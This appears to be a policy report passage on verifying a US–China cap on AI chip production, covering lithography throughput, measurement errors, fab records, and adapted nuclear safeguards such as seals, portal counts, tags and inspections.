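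Even an exact count of machines does not determine how many wafers they can print. All of ASML's current EUV machines, the NXE:3800E, can be upgraded from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Transcript investor call Q1 2026* (2026). If a state had 100 of them under a cap of 100, upgrading them all would add as much capacity as four or five extra machines. ASML expects this line of machines to reach 330 wafers an hour in 2031, according to its *Transcript video Q1 2026* (2026). That is about twice the 160 that van Gerven gives in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips for the NXE:3800E's predecessor.

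New models have the same effect. In 2025 ASML expected its customers to add about 30 per cent more EUV capacity than the year before with about the same number of new machines, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Immersion machines are also improving. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* advertises an average productivity gain of 5 per cent over 12 months, and says that upgrade packages can bring any machine in the company's main immersion line up to the latest technology.

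Negotiators could deal with this by weighting each machine by its rated speed, much as the Montreal Protocol weights gases by the damage they do. A machine rated at 230 wafers an hour would count as 1.15 machines rated at 200. The inspectorate would then need to know about every upgrade. ASML sells and installs most of them, but Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have also improved their machines with upgrades from secondary channels, which would not appear in ASML's records.

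### From machine-hours to exposures

A rated speed holds only under stated conditions. ASML specifies that an older EUV model, the NXE:3400B, prints at least 125 wafers an hour when each wafer has 96 fields of 26 by 33 millimetres and the dose is 20 millijoules per square centimetre. The dose is the amount of light energy the film receives. Fine features often need a higher dose, which means exposing each field for longer. The next model printed 170 wafers an hour at 20 millijoules but only 135 at another dose setting, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C*. An outsider who doesn't know the dose could therefore be wrong about that machine's output by a fifth.

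The share of time that machines run is also uncertain. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reported an average uptime of about 75 per cent for EUV machines around 2019, or about 85 per cent for customers who put off ASML's updates. In *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, ASML claims more than 97 per cent for a mature immersion model.

A machine's uptime includes time when it is not printing. The E10 standard from SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, divides a machine's time into six states: productive, standby, engineering, scheduled downtime, unscheduled downtime and time when the fab has not scheduled the machine to run. Standby and engineering count as uptime, so a machine can have an uptime of 97 per cent and spend half the year waiting for wafers. A cap on machine-hours would have to limit productive time, and the fab would have an incentive to record production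 as engineering work.

Exposures are easier to define, and the machine's software already logs them. Each entry typically shows the time, the wafer, the settings and the mask, which is the plate that carries the pattern for one layer. The log is exact to the wafer, but it also records the dose and the order of the layers, which are parts of the fab's recipe and among the details its operator would most want to keep from competitors.

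ASML reports that its latest immersion machines have achieved an actual output of more than 6,000 wafers a day, or about 2.2 million exposures a year. The rated speed in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* is 330 wafers an hour, which would come to 2.9 million a year without interruptions. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues for tighter export controls and uses a ceiling of 2.4 million exposures a year. That corresponds to 275 wafers an hour with no downtime, which is a little high for an average year but not unreasonable.

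### Passes per wafer

The number of passes depends on how the fab prints its finest layers. An EUV machine may need only one pass, while the simplest method with DUV splits the pattern over several exposures, each with its own mask.

A second method needs fewer exposures. The fab prints a set of widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the original lines. Two strips of film remain for each line. Repeating the process turns each strip into two, so one exposure has produced four lines, though the fab usually needs further exposures to cut the lines to length. *SemiAnalysis' The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an analysis from early 2023 that also favoured tighter controls, worked out what this makes possible. The finest wiring in the 5-nanometre class repeats every 28 nanometres. To get there by quadrupling, the machine has to print lines that repeat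 every 112 nanometres, each 56 nanometres wide. The quality factor in the formula for feature size is then

*k* = 56 × 1.35 / 193 ≈ 0.39

which is easier than the 0.3 that a good fab can manage. By the same calculation, even a DUV machine without water could print the wiring of a 7-nanometre chip. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that this would cost more. Still, a cap that covered only immersion machines would leave a way around it, and a fab could save exposures by doing more coating and etching on machines that the cap did not cover.

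AEI estimates that a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen critical layers need two to four immersion exposures each, or 24 to 48 in total. AEI concludes that, per wafer, Chinese fabs use immersion machines for 1.5 to 2 times as many hours as Taiwan's TSMC uses its best EUV machines. If an inspectorate assumed 24 exposures for the critical layers when the fab needed 48, the inspectorate would estimate twice as many wafers as the fab had processed.

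Some exposures produce no additional wafer. After developing the film, the fab measures whether the new layer lines up with the one below. If it does not, engineers can strip off the film, coat the wafer again and repeat the exposure, a process called rework. They can do this only before etching, which makes the pattern permanent. If 3 per cent of exposures are rework, a wafer count calculated from exposures will be about 3 per cent too high unless it accounts for them.

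Fabs also run test wafers to check their machines and try out new processes, and often polish and reuse them. The share of exposures that go to test wafers varies a good deal, since a new process may need far more of them than a settled one. If an outsider assumes the share is 5 per cent when it is actually 15 per cent, the estimate of saleable wafers will be about 12 per cent too high. A fab could also pass off production as testing, so the parties might do better to count all wafers and set the limit a little higher.

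### Wafers and good chips

A fab keeps an exact count of its wafers. Each wafer normally carries a laser-marked identifier in a standard SEMI format, and the fab's software uses another SEMI standard, E90, to track it from machine to machine. Wafers travel in closed carriers of 25, and each may take months to finish. The weakness for an outside inspector is that the fab assigns and records the identifiers itself, so it could falsify them.

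A wafer count reveals less than a log of exposures because it contains nothing about the recipe, but it does show how much the fab produces. A competitor that also learned the number of working chips could calculate the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and estimate the fab's costs.

Chipmakers often approximate yield with the formula

yield = e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Take a chip of 5 square centimetres, of which about 110 fit on a wafer. With 0.12 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 55 per cent, or about 60 good chips. If the fab reduces the defects to 0.08, the yield rises to 67 per cent and the same wafer gives about 74 good chips. That is over a fifth more, without any change in machines, exposures or wafers.

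The extra defects from repeated patterning lower the yield. AEI cites estimates as low as 20 per cent for the 5-nanometre process at SMIC, which prints Huawei's processors. American Affairs also describes low and inconsistent yields on SMIC's DUV machines. At 20 per cent, the wafer in the example would give 22 good chips. Such a fab could nearly triple its output under a wafer cap by matching a fab that gets 55 per cent. The United States, whose chipmakers can use EUV, would presumably take this into account when the parties chose the unit for the cap.

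Finished chips are closer to what the parties care about, and the fab or its contractors test every one. But the owner decides which chips pass. Designers often include spare circuits so that the firm can switch off a faulty part and still sell the chip, perhaps as a cheaper model. Some AI processors also combine two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. According to AEI, Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 accelerators in 2025 and has a target of 1.6 million dies for 2026. At two dies per accelerator, the target would equal the 2025 shipments.

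### Computing power as a unit

A cap on the number of chips would encourage each state to make more powerful ones, so the parties might prefer to limit total computing power. US export rules already measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long gets about the same score.

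The US rule of November 2026 on remote access measures whole data centres in TPP. *KI-Chip-Exportregeln (2026)*, from a German investors' site, puts the threshold at 12 million TPP in total, citing the law firm K&L Gates. A data centre above that threshold, wherever it is, needs a licence to provide computing to companies headquartered in China. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of these chips.

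TPP comes from a chip's design, so inspectors need not measure each chip. Companies usually publish the speeds of the AI chips they sell, so disclosure would reveal little new except their sales figures. Disclosure would be more awkward for chips that a company or an army makes only for its own use. TPP also leaves out memory speed, which often determines how much useful work an AI chip can do. If the inspectors' chip count is off by 20 per cent, their estimate of total computing power will be off by 20 per cent too.

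### Machines that make both kinds of chip

So far the machine in the example has printed only AI chips, but most machines do not. ASML says chipmakers use the NXT:1980Fi for both advanced and mature chips, and a fab can switch a machine from one to the other by loading different masks and settings. Memory chips need lithography too. Memory makers accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's machine sales by value in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

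Export controls already have trouble separating advanced chip production from older production. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two Chinese fab buildings that US rules treat as separate. One makes advanced chips and is restricted, while the other is allowed to import machines because it makes only older types. An enclosed bridge for wafers connects them, and SemiAnalysis doubted that the two buildings keep their work separate.

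AEI estimates that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, or 70 per cent of the 129 that ASML shipped. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), also an argument for tighter controls, gives the same share. At 2.4 million passes each a year, these machines could make 216 million in total. If a 7-nanometre wafer needs 24 to 48 immersion passes, that is enough for 4.5 to 9 million wafers a year. AEI puts the number at "several million".

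Huawei would need far fewer wafers to meet its target of 1.6 million dies. Even if a wafer held only 60 dies and four-fifths of them failed, about 133,000 wafers would be enough, or 3 per cent of the lower estimate. So either the estimate is much too high or immersion machines are not what limits Huawei's output. Both are probably true, since the machines also print ordinary chips and AEI lists memory and packaging as bottlenecks too. A cap on immersion machines would have to be extremely low to limit China's AI chip production directly, and a much higher cap would already stop the production of car and phone chips.

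A cap on AI chips, or on the wafers that carry them, would avoid this, but inspectors would have to tell these wafers from the rest. They could use mask records to do so. Apart from rework, every wafer of a given design passes once under each of its masks. Counting the passes under one mask therefore gives the number of wafers of that design, whether each wafer needs 15 passes in total or 20. The count would have to include any duplicates of that mask. It would also reveal how much each customer was ordering, which is sensitive information. The pattern on the mask is more sensitive because it is part of the chip's design, but without seeing it an inspector would have only the fab's word that a mask belonged to a phone chip.

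### How the errors combine

The table shows how much the calculated number of AI chips changes when one input varies and the others stay the same. The ranges for rework, test wafers and shared time are assumptions.

| Input | Change | Effect on calculated output |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at a different dose (NXE:3400C) | 170 to 135 wafers an hour | 21% lower |
| Upgrade (NXE:3800E) | 220 to 230 wafers an hour | 5% higher |
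| Uptime (EUV machines around 2019) | 75% to 85% | 13% higher |
| Passes per wafer | 20 to 15 | 33% higher |
| Rework | 0 to 3% of exposures | 3% lower |
| Test wafers | 5% to 15% of exposures | 11% lower |
| Yield | 55% to 20% | 64% lower |
| Machine time spent on AI chips | 100% to 50% | 50% lower |

An analyst with good general knowledge of the industry could narrow these ranges. Suppose the standard error is 10 per cent for speed, 6 for working time, 14 for passes per wafer, 5 for rework and test wafers together, and 15 for yield. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

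√(10² + 6² + 14² + 5² + 15²) ≈ 24 per cent

By the 3.29σ rule, the smallest excess the analyst could reliably detect is then 79 per cent of the cap. With a cap of 4.2 million chips, a state could make 3.3 million extra before detection became reliable. For wafers, whose count does not depend on yield, the figure is 62 per cent. Neither figure includes uncertainty about how much machine time went to ordinary chips. That uncertainty could easily be larger than all the others combined.

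Errors of that size would make a cap unenforceable. The earlier example of a wafer cap assumed a standard error of 2 per cent, which an inspectorate could achieve only with records from inside the fab.

### Who has the records

The fab's own records are far more accurate than any estimate from machine specifications, but most of them belong to the company whose output the agreement would limit.

| Unit | Main existing record | Accuracy for the company that keeps it | What disclosure reveals |
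|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Manufacturer's deliveries, fab's equipment list | Exact | Capacity and expansion plans |
| Machine-hours | Machine logs | Exact, but the fab classifies the time | How busy the fab is |
| Exposures | Machine logs | Exact | Number of layers and parts of the recipe |
| Wafers | Factory tracking software | Exact | Production volume |
| Finished chips | Test and packaging records | Exact, once "good" has a definition | Yield and customers' orders |
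| Computing power | Chip ratings and production figures | Depends on the rating method | Total supply of AI hardware |

Electricity meters are a partial exception, because a power company can read them without the fab's software. An EUV machine draws on the order of a megawatt, so a meter on its supply could show that a supposedly idle machine was running, but not whether it was processing 220 wafers an hour or 230. The whole fab's electricity bill is even less informative, because air handling, pumps and cooling run day and night regardless of how many wafers the fab processes.

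The manufacturer is the other outside source, because engineers who service a machine can read its logs, see which upgrades it has, and notice if it has moved. AEI and CNAS both say that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and CNAS claims that only ASML can provide it. That claim is probably too strong, since Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have been using other engineers and grey-market parts on older ASML machines. According to IO+, yields would fall after 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. ASML would also have no records of Chinese-made machines. If China makes the planned 25 by the end of 2027, they would equal about 7 per cent of the 343 immersion machines it is thought to have already.

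The Netherlands would not be a party to a US–China agreement, so ASML could share its service data only with Dutch consent. The MATCH Act would make the data harder to get. If ASML's engineers had to stop visiting Chinese fabs, the company would gradually lose track of which machines were running, how fast they were running and where they had been moved.

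## Safeguards techniques applied to a capped fab

Several research groups have published designs for verifying AI agreements, and a few of these designs cover chip fabs. All are desk studies based on treaty texts, engineering literature and interviews. No government or company appears to have tried the fab measures in a working plant.

### The published designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent AI far more capable than humans until developers know how to build it safely, has written more about fabs than most organisations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed that inspectors use visits, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab has the capacity it claims and is not making or shipping chips without authorisation. They rated this as highly feasible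 within a year. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) gave fab inspections only a medium rating, meaning they would take significant effort to put into practice. Their examples included checking that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips. That is harder than looking for unauthorised production, which may explain the lower rating, but both ratings are rough judgments. Neither paper details how inspectors would count the chips.

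MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to a production cap. Under Article VI, inspectors would track every AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. A plant where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. Paragraph 7 would let the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, limit total annual production. The limit would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly, but would keep a state from building up excess capacity and stockpiles before withdrawing. The draft gives no figure for the limit and leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex.

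*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also suggests inspecting fabs, or monitoring them continuously, to learn how many chips they make and of what kind. It cites the OPCW's inspections of chemical plants as its precedent. Those inspections show that companies can tolerate inspectors on their premises. But the OPCW does not limit how much of an industrial chemical is produced, so its inspections provide little evidence about how to count output against a cap.

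Other designs focus on how data centres use their chips. Two of the longest are in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues). In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed.

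*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs, and two would cap production, but none combines a cap with fab inspections. The inspection that a production cap would need has therefore largely not been designed. The paper leaves out commercial and legal obstacles and does not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

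Most of these designs rely on the small number of plants that can make AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and think that only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that tracking production would become much harder if the supply chain spread out. This concentration helps less in a bilateral agreement between the US and China, because most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan. The cap would have to count chips that Taiwanese fabs make for American companies, or it would limit the American side very little.

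### Splitting the cap into two tests

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of chip use into two jobs: checking that declared uses follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. Negotiators could divide a production cap in the same way. Let *N* be the limit on wafers a year, *D* the number a state declares, and *U* the number it makes without declaring them. The state keeps to the cap if

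*D* + *U* ≤ *N*

Inspectors have no figure for *U*, so the agreement could add a rule that all production must be declared. The state then has to meet two conditions:

*D* ≤ *N* and *U* = 0

The cap can be split into two rules. The state's declared production must stay within the limit, and the state must make no undeclared wafers. Inspectors check the first rule by comparing the state's own figures with the limit. One confirmed undeclared wafer violates the second. Together, the rules are stricter than the original cap. A state that declares 90,000 wafers and secretly makes 2,000 more is still below a limit of 100,000, but it has broken the second rule. Both governments would have to accept the stricter terms in exchange for a rule that inspectors can test.

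It would seem to follow that the nuclear techniques for finding forbidden things keep their force outside declared fabs and lose it inside them. However, a state can make undeclared wafers in either place. Let *H* be the number it hides inside declared fabs and *S* the number it makes at secret sites:

*U* = *H* + *S*

The rule allows no secret fabs and no undeclared wafers in declared fabs. At a secret site, the lithography machine itself would be evidence of a violation. Inside a declared fab, the inspector expects to see machines and wafers, and an undeclared wafer looks the same as a declared one. Safeguards techniques are useful there only if something distinguishes the two.

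In the following examples, a fab is allowed to start 100,000 wafers a year. Each wafer spends about three months on the production line, so roughly 25,000 are in process at any time. Suppose the owner secretly starts another 6,580 wafers a year, the smallest excess that inspectors could reliably detect if they had to estimate output with a standard error of 2 per cent.

### Declarations and design information

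The owner would declare the floor plan, the exits, the machines and their upgrades, and the number of wafers the fab can process. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagined a similar duty for states to report the location, specifications and identifiers of AI chips and of the machines that make them. Baker offered this to show that inspectors could adapt nuclear methods to chips, not as a policy suggestion.

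Inspectors could walk through the building with the plans, as they do at an enrichment plant, and look for any machine, doorway or wafer track that the plans don't show. They would also learn the fab's maximum output. If it could process 130,000 wafers, more than the cap allows, the extra capacity might be for cheating, but the owner might also want it for maintenance, a new product or busy months. Spare capacity would be suspicious in itself only if the agreement limited capacity to little more than the permitted output and required any surplus machines to be sealed.

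Fabs also change more often than enrichment plants. Owners add, remove, upgrade and adjust machines, so the declared design would soon be out of date. Requiring owners to give notice before each change would help, because an unannounced machine would then be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to judge what the owner wanted it for.

### Counting wafers and chips

Wafers are easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them. In a year when the fab starts 100,000, ships 93,000 and scraps 4,000, the balance is

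25,000 + 100,000 − 93,000 − 4,000 = 28,000

If the building holds 28,000 wafers at the end of the year, no declared wafers are missing. But the balance would also close if the owner left 6,580 wafers out of both the starts and the shipments, just as the operator of an enrichment plant can leave out both secret feed and secret product.

A count of the blank wafers arriving at the fab would catch this if it came from someone other than the fab, such as the wafer supplier. The fab could easily claim that any surplus was used for tests, so this check too works best if test wafers count toward the limit. The inspectorate could also issue the identifiers that suppliers mark on the blanks, so that the fab no longer controlled the numbering.

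Accounting for finished chips also requires counting rejects. If a fab processes 100,000 wafers a year, each holding 110 chips, and reports that 50 per cent of the chips work when the true figure is 55 per cent, it can hide 550,000 good chips among the supposed rejects. Low yields are lawful, and they are common with difficult processes. Scher and colleagues would treat broken AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Applying that rule at the fab would remove the benefit of exaggerating the number of rejects.

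Inspectors could also count high-bandwidth memory, which most AI processors use. Manufacturers stack this memory in layers and place it beside the processor. If each processor needs six stacks, a country with six million stacks can complete at most a million processors. Rotor counts put a similar limit on Iran's centrifuges, and both limits fail if the country has an uncounted source of the part. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three producers of high-bandwidth memory, all American or South Korean, but China is trying to build up its own supply.

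The memory also helps to distinguish AI chips from phone chips. Scher and colleagues expect the two to be easy to tell apart by the amount of memory and the circuits for multiplying matrices. However, manufacturers add the memory during packaging, after the wafer has left the fab, so an inspector who wanted to recognise an AI processor on the wafer would have to examine its circuit pattern. If the cap covers only AI chips, the packaging plant may be a better place to count them.

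### Portal counts

Monitors at the fab's exit could count shipments without using the fab's software. Production of 100,000 wafers a year, packed 25 to a box, comes to about 11 boxes a day. The undeclared wafers would add about five boxes a week. If monitors counted every box correctly, they would notice the excess, and the 2 per cent error would no longer matter.

The monitors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile stage. One person can carry a box of wafers containing about 1,500 good chips. Monitors at a fab would therefore have to cover staff entrances, waste collections and deliveries as well as the loading dock. Some wafers lawfully leave for polishing or outside processing and later come back, so the monitors would also have to match returns with departures.

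The agreement could require all wafers to leave through one gate in boxes sealed by the inspectorate. A monitor at the gate would count the wafers, and any wafer leaving by another route would be a violation. Because this method measures the declared total directly, it is probably the best one for a cap on wafers. It would not work for a cap on exposures, because the monitor could not detect whether a wafer went through a machine 15 times or 20.

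### Seals on idle machines

A state that owned 120 lithography machines and had permission to run 100 could put the other 20 under seal. Inspectors could then confirm zero use of those 20 by checking that the seals were intact, as they do in a nuclear store. The seals would provide no information about the 100 unsealed machines.

Technicians may need to open a sealed machine to maintain it or protect its optics, so a broken seal could have a harmless cause. Inspectors could avoid many of these cases by sealing only the port where wafers enter. Staff could then keep the machine powered and clean but could not print wafers. A fibre-optic seal that records each opening would show when someone had broken it. Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard for AI hardware, as it is for the IAEA, because nobody can make equipment that a determined state cannot break into.

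Sealed machines would still give a state spare capacity for breakout. A state that withdrew from the agreement could cut the seals the same day and, in this example, gain 20 per cent more capacity. Storing an essential part of each machine in another country would slow breakout, but the owner would be reluctant to send those parts abroad.

### Cameras

A camera above the production line would record wafer carriers moving day and night as part of normal production. Inspectors could try to count the carriers entering each lithography machine, but a carrier may hold one to 25 wafers. The recordings would also show which machines the wafers visited and in what order, which could reveal parts of the fab's process.

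Cameras are more useful where no activity is permitted. They could cover an emergency exit, a bay of sealed machines, or the wide doors that a lithography machine needs to leave the building. A fab occasionally moves a machine for lawful reasons, so the owner would have to announce each move in advance. Any unannounced movement on the recording would need an explanation.

Inspectors could also use a camera that counts wafers and releases only the total. Each government would have to trust that the camera counted accurately and did not secretly send pictures to the other. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem in data centres, where both sides would have to vet the monitoring devices. They say that much of the necessary technology is unbuilt or untested.

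### Tags on machines and chips

If every permitted lithography machine had a tag that nobody could copy, an untagged machine in a fab would be a violation. The method Fetter and Garwin described for missiles and tanks would transfer almost unchanged, and lithography machines are large and few enough to make it practical. Replacement parts are the main complication. If the tag is on the frame, owners could build a second machine out of spares, or move the frame and claim that what remains is a collection of parts. The projection optics would be a better place for the tag, since they are among the hardest components to make. Owners could still lawfully raise output by upgrading a tagged machine, so tags would help verify a cap on the number of machines but not a cap on wafer output.

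Tagging chips would extend the test beyond the fab. The inspectorate could issue one tag for each chip allowed under the year's limit, then look for untagged chips in data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined state. They mention two stronger methods: a secret digital key inside the chip, and a "physical unclonable function", which derives an identity from tiny accidental manufacturing differences between chips.

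An untagged chip would be lawful only if it was made before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, all made without treaty tags. A cheat could claim that a new chip was one of these. That claim would fail for chip models released after the agreement, so the tags would become more useful as manufacturers replaced their designs. Until then, the parties would need a register of the old chips.

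### Short-notice inspection

An unannounced inspection of a fab would reveal much more if the owner had to record each wafer before its first exposure, in a log that he could not change afterwards, as in the mailbox arrangement used at enrichment plants. Without such a log, an inspector would see machines running and wafers in process, and would learn little. At any time, about 1,600 of the wafers in the building would be undeclared, in about 66 of nearly 1,070 carriers. If the inspector picked 60 carriers at random and looked up one wafer from each in the log, she would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one that was not in it.

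The three months that a wafer spends in the fab help inspectors greatly. A cheat at an enrichment plant can remove a cylinder of undeclared product soon after filling it, but a chipmaker has to keep each undeclared wafer in the building for the full three months, because removing it early ruins it. However, 66 carriers would fit in a delivery van, so the chipmaker might still hide them after an inspector arrives at the gate and before she reaches the production line. To prevent this, the host would have to stop all movement of wafers as soon as the inspector named the fab, as New START required for missiles. A long stoppage could spoil wafers that were between steps, so the freeze might have to apply only to storage areas and exits.

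Staff would leave some wafers out of the log by mistake. Checking wafers against the log would also miss an extra production wafer that the owner had recorded as a test, unless tests counted toward the limit.

### Environmental sampling

Swipe samples would lose almost all their value in a capped fab, because none of the materials they would pick up are forbidden. A cloth would pick up silicon, metals and residues of light-sensitive film whether the fab prints 50,000 wafers a year or 150,000. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison does not include chemical sampling among its physical detection methods.

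Sampling could have a small role if the agreement barred a whole process from certain sites. EUV machines make their light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, so finding tin in a fab that had declared only DUV machines might justify a closer look. But most solder is mainly tin, so a trace could also have come from a circuit board. A residue found only in EUV film would be better evidence, unless the fab had stored the film for a lawful experiment.

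Measuring gases in the outside air, as scientists did with CFC-11, has a similar problem. Fabs release small amounts of long-lived fluorine gases from etching and cleaning, but display factories release some of the same gases, and many plants destroy most of what they use before it reaches the chimney. Even if the source were a fab, the measurement would not show whether it was declared.

### Satellites and electricity

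From outside, a fab that makes 106,580 wafers looks the same as one that makes 100,000. Satellites can show a new building, an extension, or an unusual number of trucks, and electricity use shows roughly whether the plant is running. Neither is nearly accurate enough to verify a cap. Ansari notes that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use, which is easier than measuring a fab's output to within a few per cent. Meters on individual lithography machines could still help confirm that the sealed ones stayed idle.

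Both methods are better suited to finding a secret fab. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to spotting the construction of new fabs. Evidence from data centres is encouraging for large buildings. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. They say data centres differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment, and an advanced fab would need plenty of that too.

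Power records would produce many false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs alongside smelters, paper mills and chemical plants as customers whose demand hardly varies, and report 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with similar demand. They still think that secret fabs would be easier to find than secret data centres, because of their size, and that nobody could secretly build a fab for the most advanced AI chips today. That may be true of a new fab on an empty site, but a government that already has a chip industry would be more likely to put extra machines into an old fab that makes car chips, and satellite images would then show no new building.

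### Challenge inspection of undeclared sites

To use the rule of zero undeclared production, inspectors need access to places the state has not declared and some idea of where to go. Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA had learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Iraq was the exception, because inspectors there had special powers after the war. The United States and China would have an advantage over the IAEA, since each has its own satellites and spies.

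A secret fab would employ hundreds of people with rare skills. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking such experts, monitoring purchases, and encouraging insiders to report violations. Baker and colleagues also include staff interviews and whistleblowers among their six proposed layers of verification, and these depend least on new technology. It is hard to say how well they would work against a government that punishes disclosure.

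Delays in inspectors' access would matter less at a fab than in the dispute over the 24 days Iran could hold inspectors off under the 2015 nuclear deal. Moving a 180-tonne EUV machine takes weeks of preparation, and satellite images would probably reveal the attempt. A state could still remove the wafers and records overnight.

The declaration rules would determine what the inspector could conclude from finding a lithography machine. If only fabs that make AI chips have to declare their machines, an undeclared one might lawfully be making car chips, and she would have to find out what it produces. Universities, research centres and packaging plants also have lithography equipment. If every immersion and EUV machine has to be listed, regardless of location or use, she could identify a violation by reading an unlisted machine's tag. This wider rule would bring thousands of ordinary activities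 and many more companies under inspection, but without it, a machine found outside declared fabs would be much weaker evidence of a violation.

### How well the division works

Swipe samples fail inside declared fabs, but other presence-based techniques can work there. An unlogged wafer, an untagged machine or a broken seal can be evidence because the agreement allows none of them. Outside declared fabs, a machine is good evidence only if the agreement has a similar rule about which machines a state must declare. The argument that presence-based techniques work outside declared fabs and fail inside them is therefore about half right.

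These rules depend on each other. The log is useful only if inspectors can reach every carrier, and the gate count is useful only if the building has no other exit. Even with all the rules in place, a fab under a wafer cap can legally produce more computing power, for example by raising its yield or switching to a better chip design. No search would find this, because it involves no forbidden object. If the parties object to it, they need to change what they cap, because adding inspectors would not prevent it.

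### Halting production or capping it

Some researchers would avoid most of this counting by stopping production altogether. Barnett and colleagues describe a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI hardware, and claim that rival states could verify it independently "with ease". They rate readiness as high for verifiably shutting down a fab and medium for inspecting one that keeps running. Satellites and electricity records would be the main evidence. They say that one country might, as a last resort, impose the moratorium without the other's agreement, but they do not explain how it would do this to a nuclear-armed rival.

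The advantage is clear from what inspectors could expect to find:

| Evidence | Halted fab | Fab running under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Falls sharply if the clean room is off | High, and nearly the same at different outputs |
| Blank wafers arriving | None | Must match the declared starts |
| Lithography machines | All sealed | Only the surplus ones sealed |
| A partly finished new wafer | A violation | Normal, so inspectors must check the log |

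The objection is that fabs would keep running under a halt on AI chips alone, because the same plants also make phone processors. Scher and colleagues, who include all three proponents of the moratorium, acknowledge that a ban on new AI chips would still require some monitoring to confirm that the fabs were making only other chips or had closed. In their treaty, they prefer to let AI chip production continue under supervision because of the benefits of using the chips.

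Supporters of a halt could answer that governments should close every advanced fab and let older ones supply phones and cars. That would restore a limit of zero on advanced chip production, but at enormous economic cost. It would also preserve American companies' large lead over Chinese companies in AI chips, so Beijing would have little reason to accept it. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a halt as the worst case, for when inspectors can no longer track what a fab makes, and governments might keep that version in reserve.

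A closed fab can also reopen. An owner who wants to restart quickly will keep the air handling on to protect the clean room, so the electricity meter will still show a heavy load. A foreign government would then need seals or visits to know that the machines were idle. Closure is easier to verify if the power is fully off, but a government would be less willing to let its fabs be shut down this way because they would take longer to restart.

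A compromise would be to close some fabs completely and let the rest run as fast as they can. Suppose the fabs that stay open have ten machines, each rated at 230 wafers an hour. Together they cannot make more than

10 × 230 × 8,760 ≈ 20 million exposures a year

If the limit equals the roughly 20 million exposures that ten machines could make running all the time, inspectors do not have to count exposures. They need to check that there are no more than ten machines, that nobody has upgraded them, and that the closed fabs are still closed. The state loses some output under this arrangement, because machines that work 80 per cent of the time would make about 16 million exposures, leaving a fifth of the allowance unused. Some chipmakers might accept this loss to keep inspectors away from their logs.

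### Checking how states use the chips

Others would check how chips are used instead of capping production. In their view, the danger comes from certain uses, such as training a very large model, while most chips do harmless work. A production cap would limit dangerous and harmless uses equally, and would not affect the 20 million chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues compare checks on chip use with nuclear safeguards, which let a country keep its reactors as long as inspectors can confirm that it uses them peacefully.

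Methods for checking how chips are used are less mature than those for counting machines and boxes. Inspectors might read records from the chips themselves, intercept the data passing between them, or measure their electricity use and rerun part of a declared task to see whether the result matches. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful but expect a state could get around the technical measures until researchers make substantial progress.

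Supporters of production controls reply that inspectors cannot check a chip they have not found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says the effectiveness of use checks depends on how much of the total stock they cover. Coverage would start low if inspectors had to rely on public information. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and governments could do better. Still, *The Closing Window* says tracking new chips is much easier than finding ones already sold.

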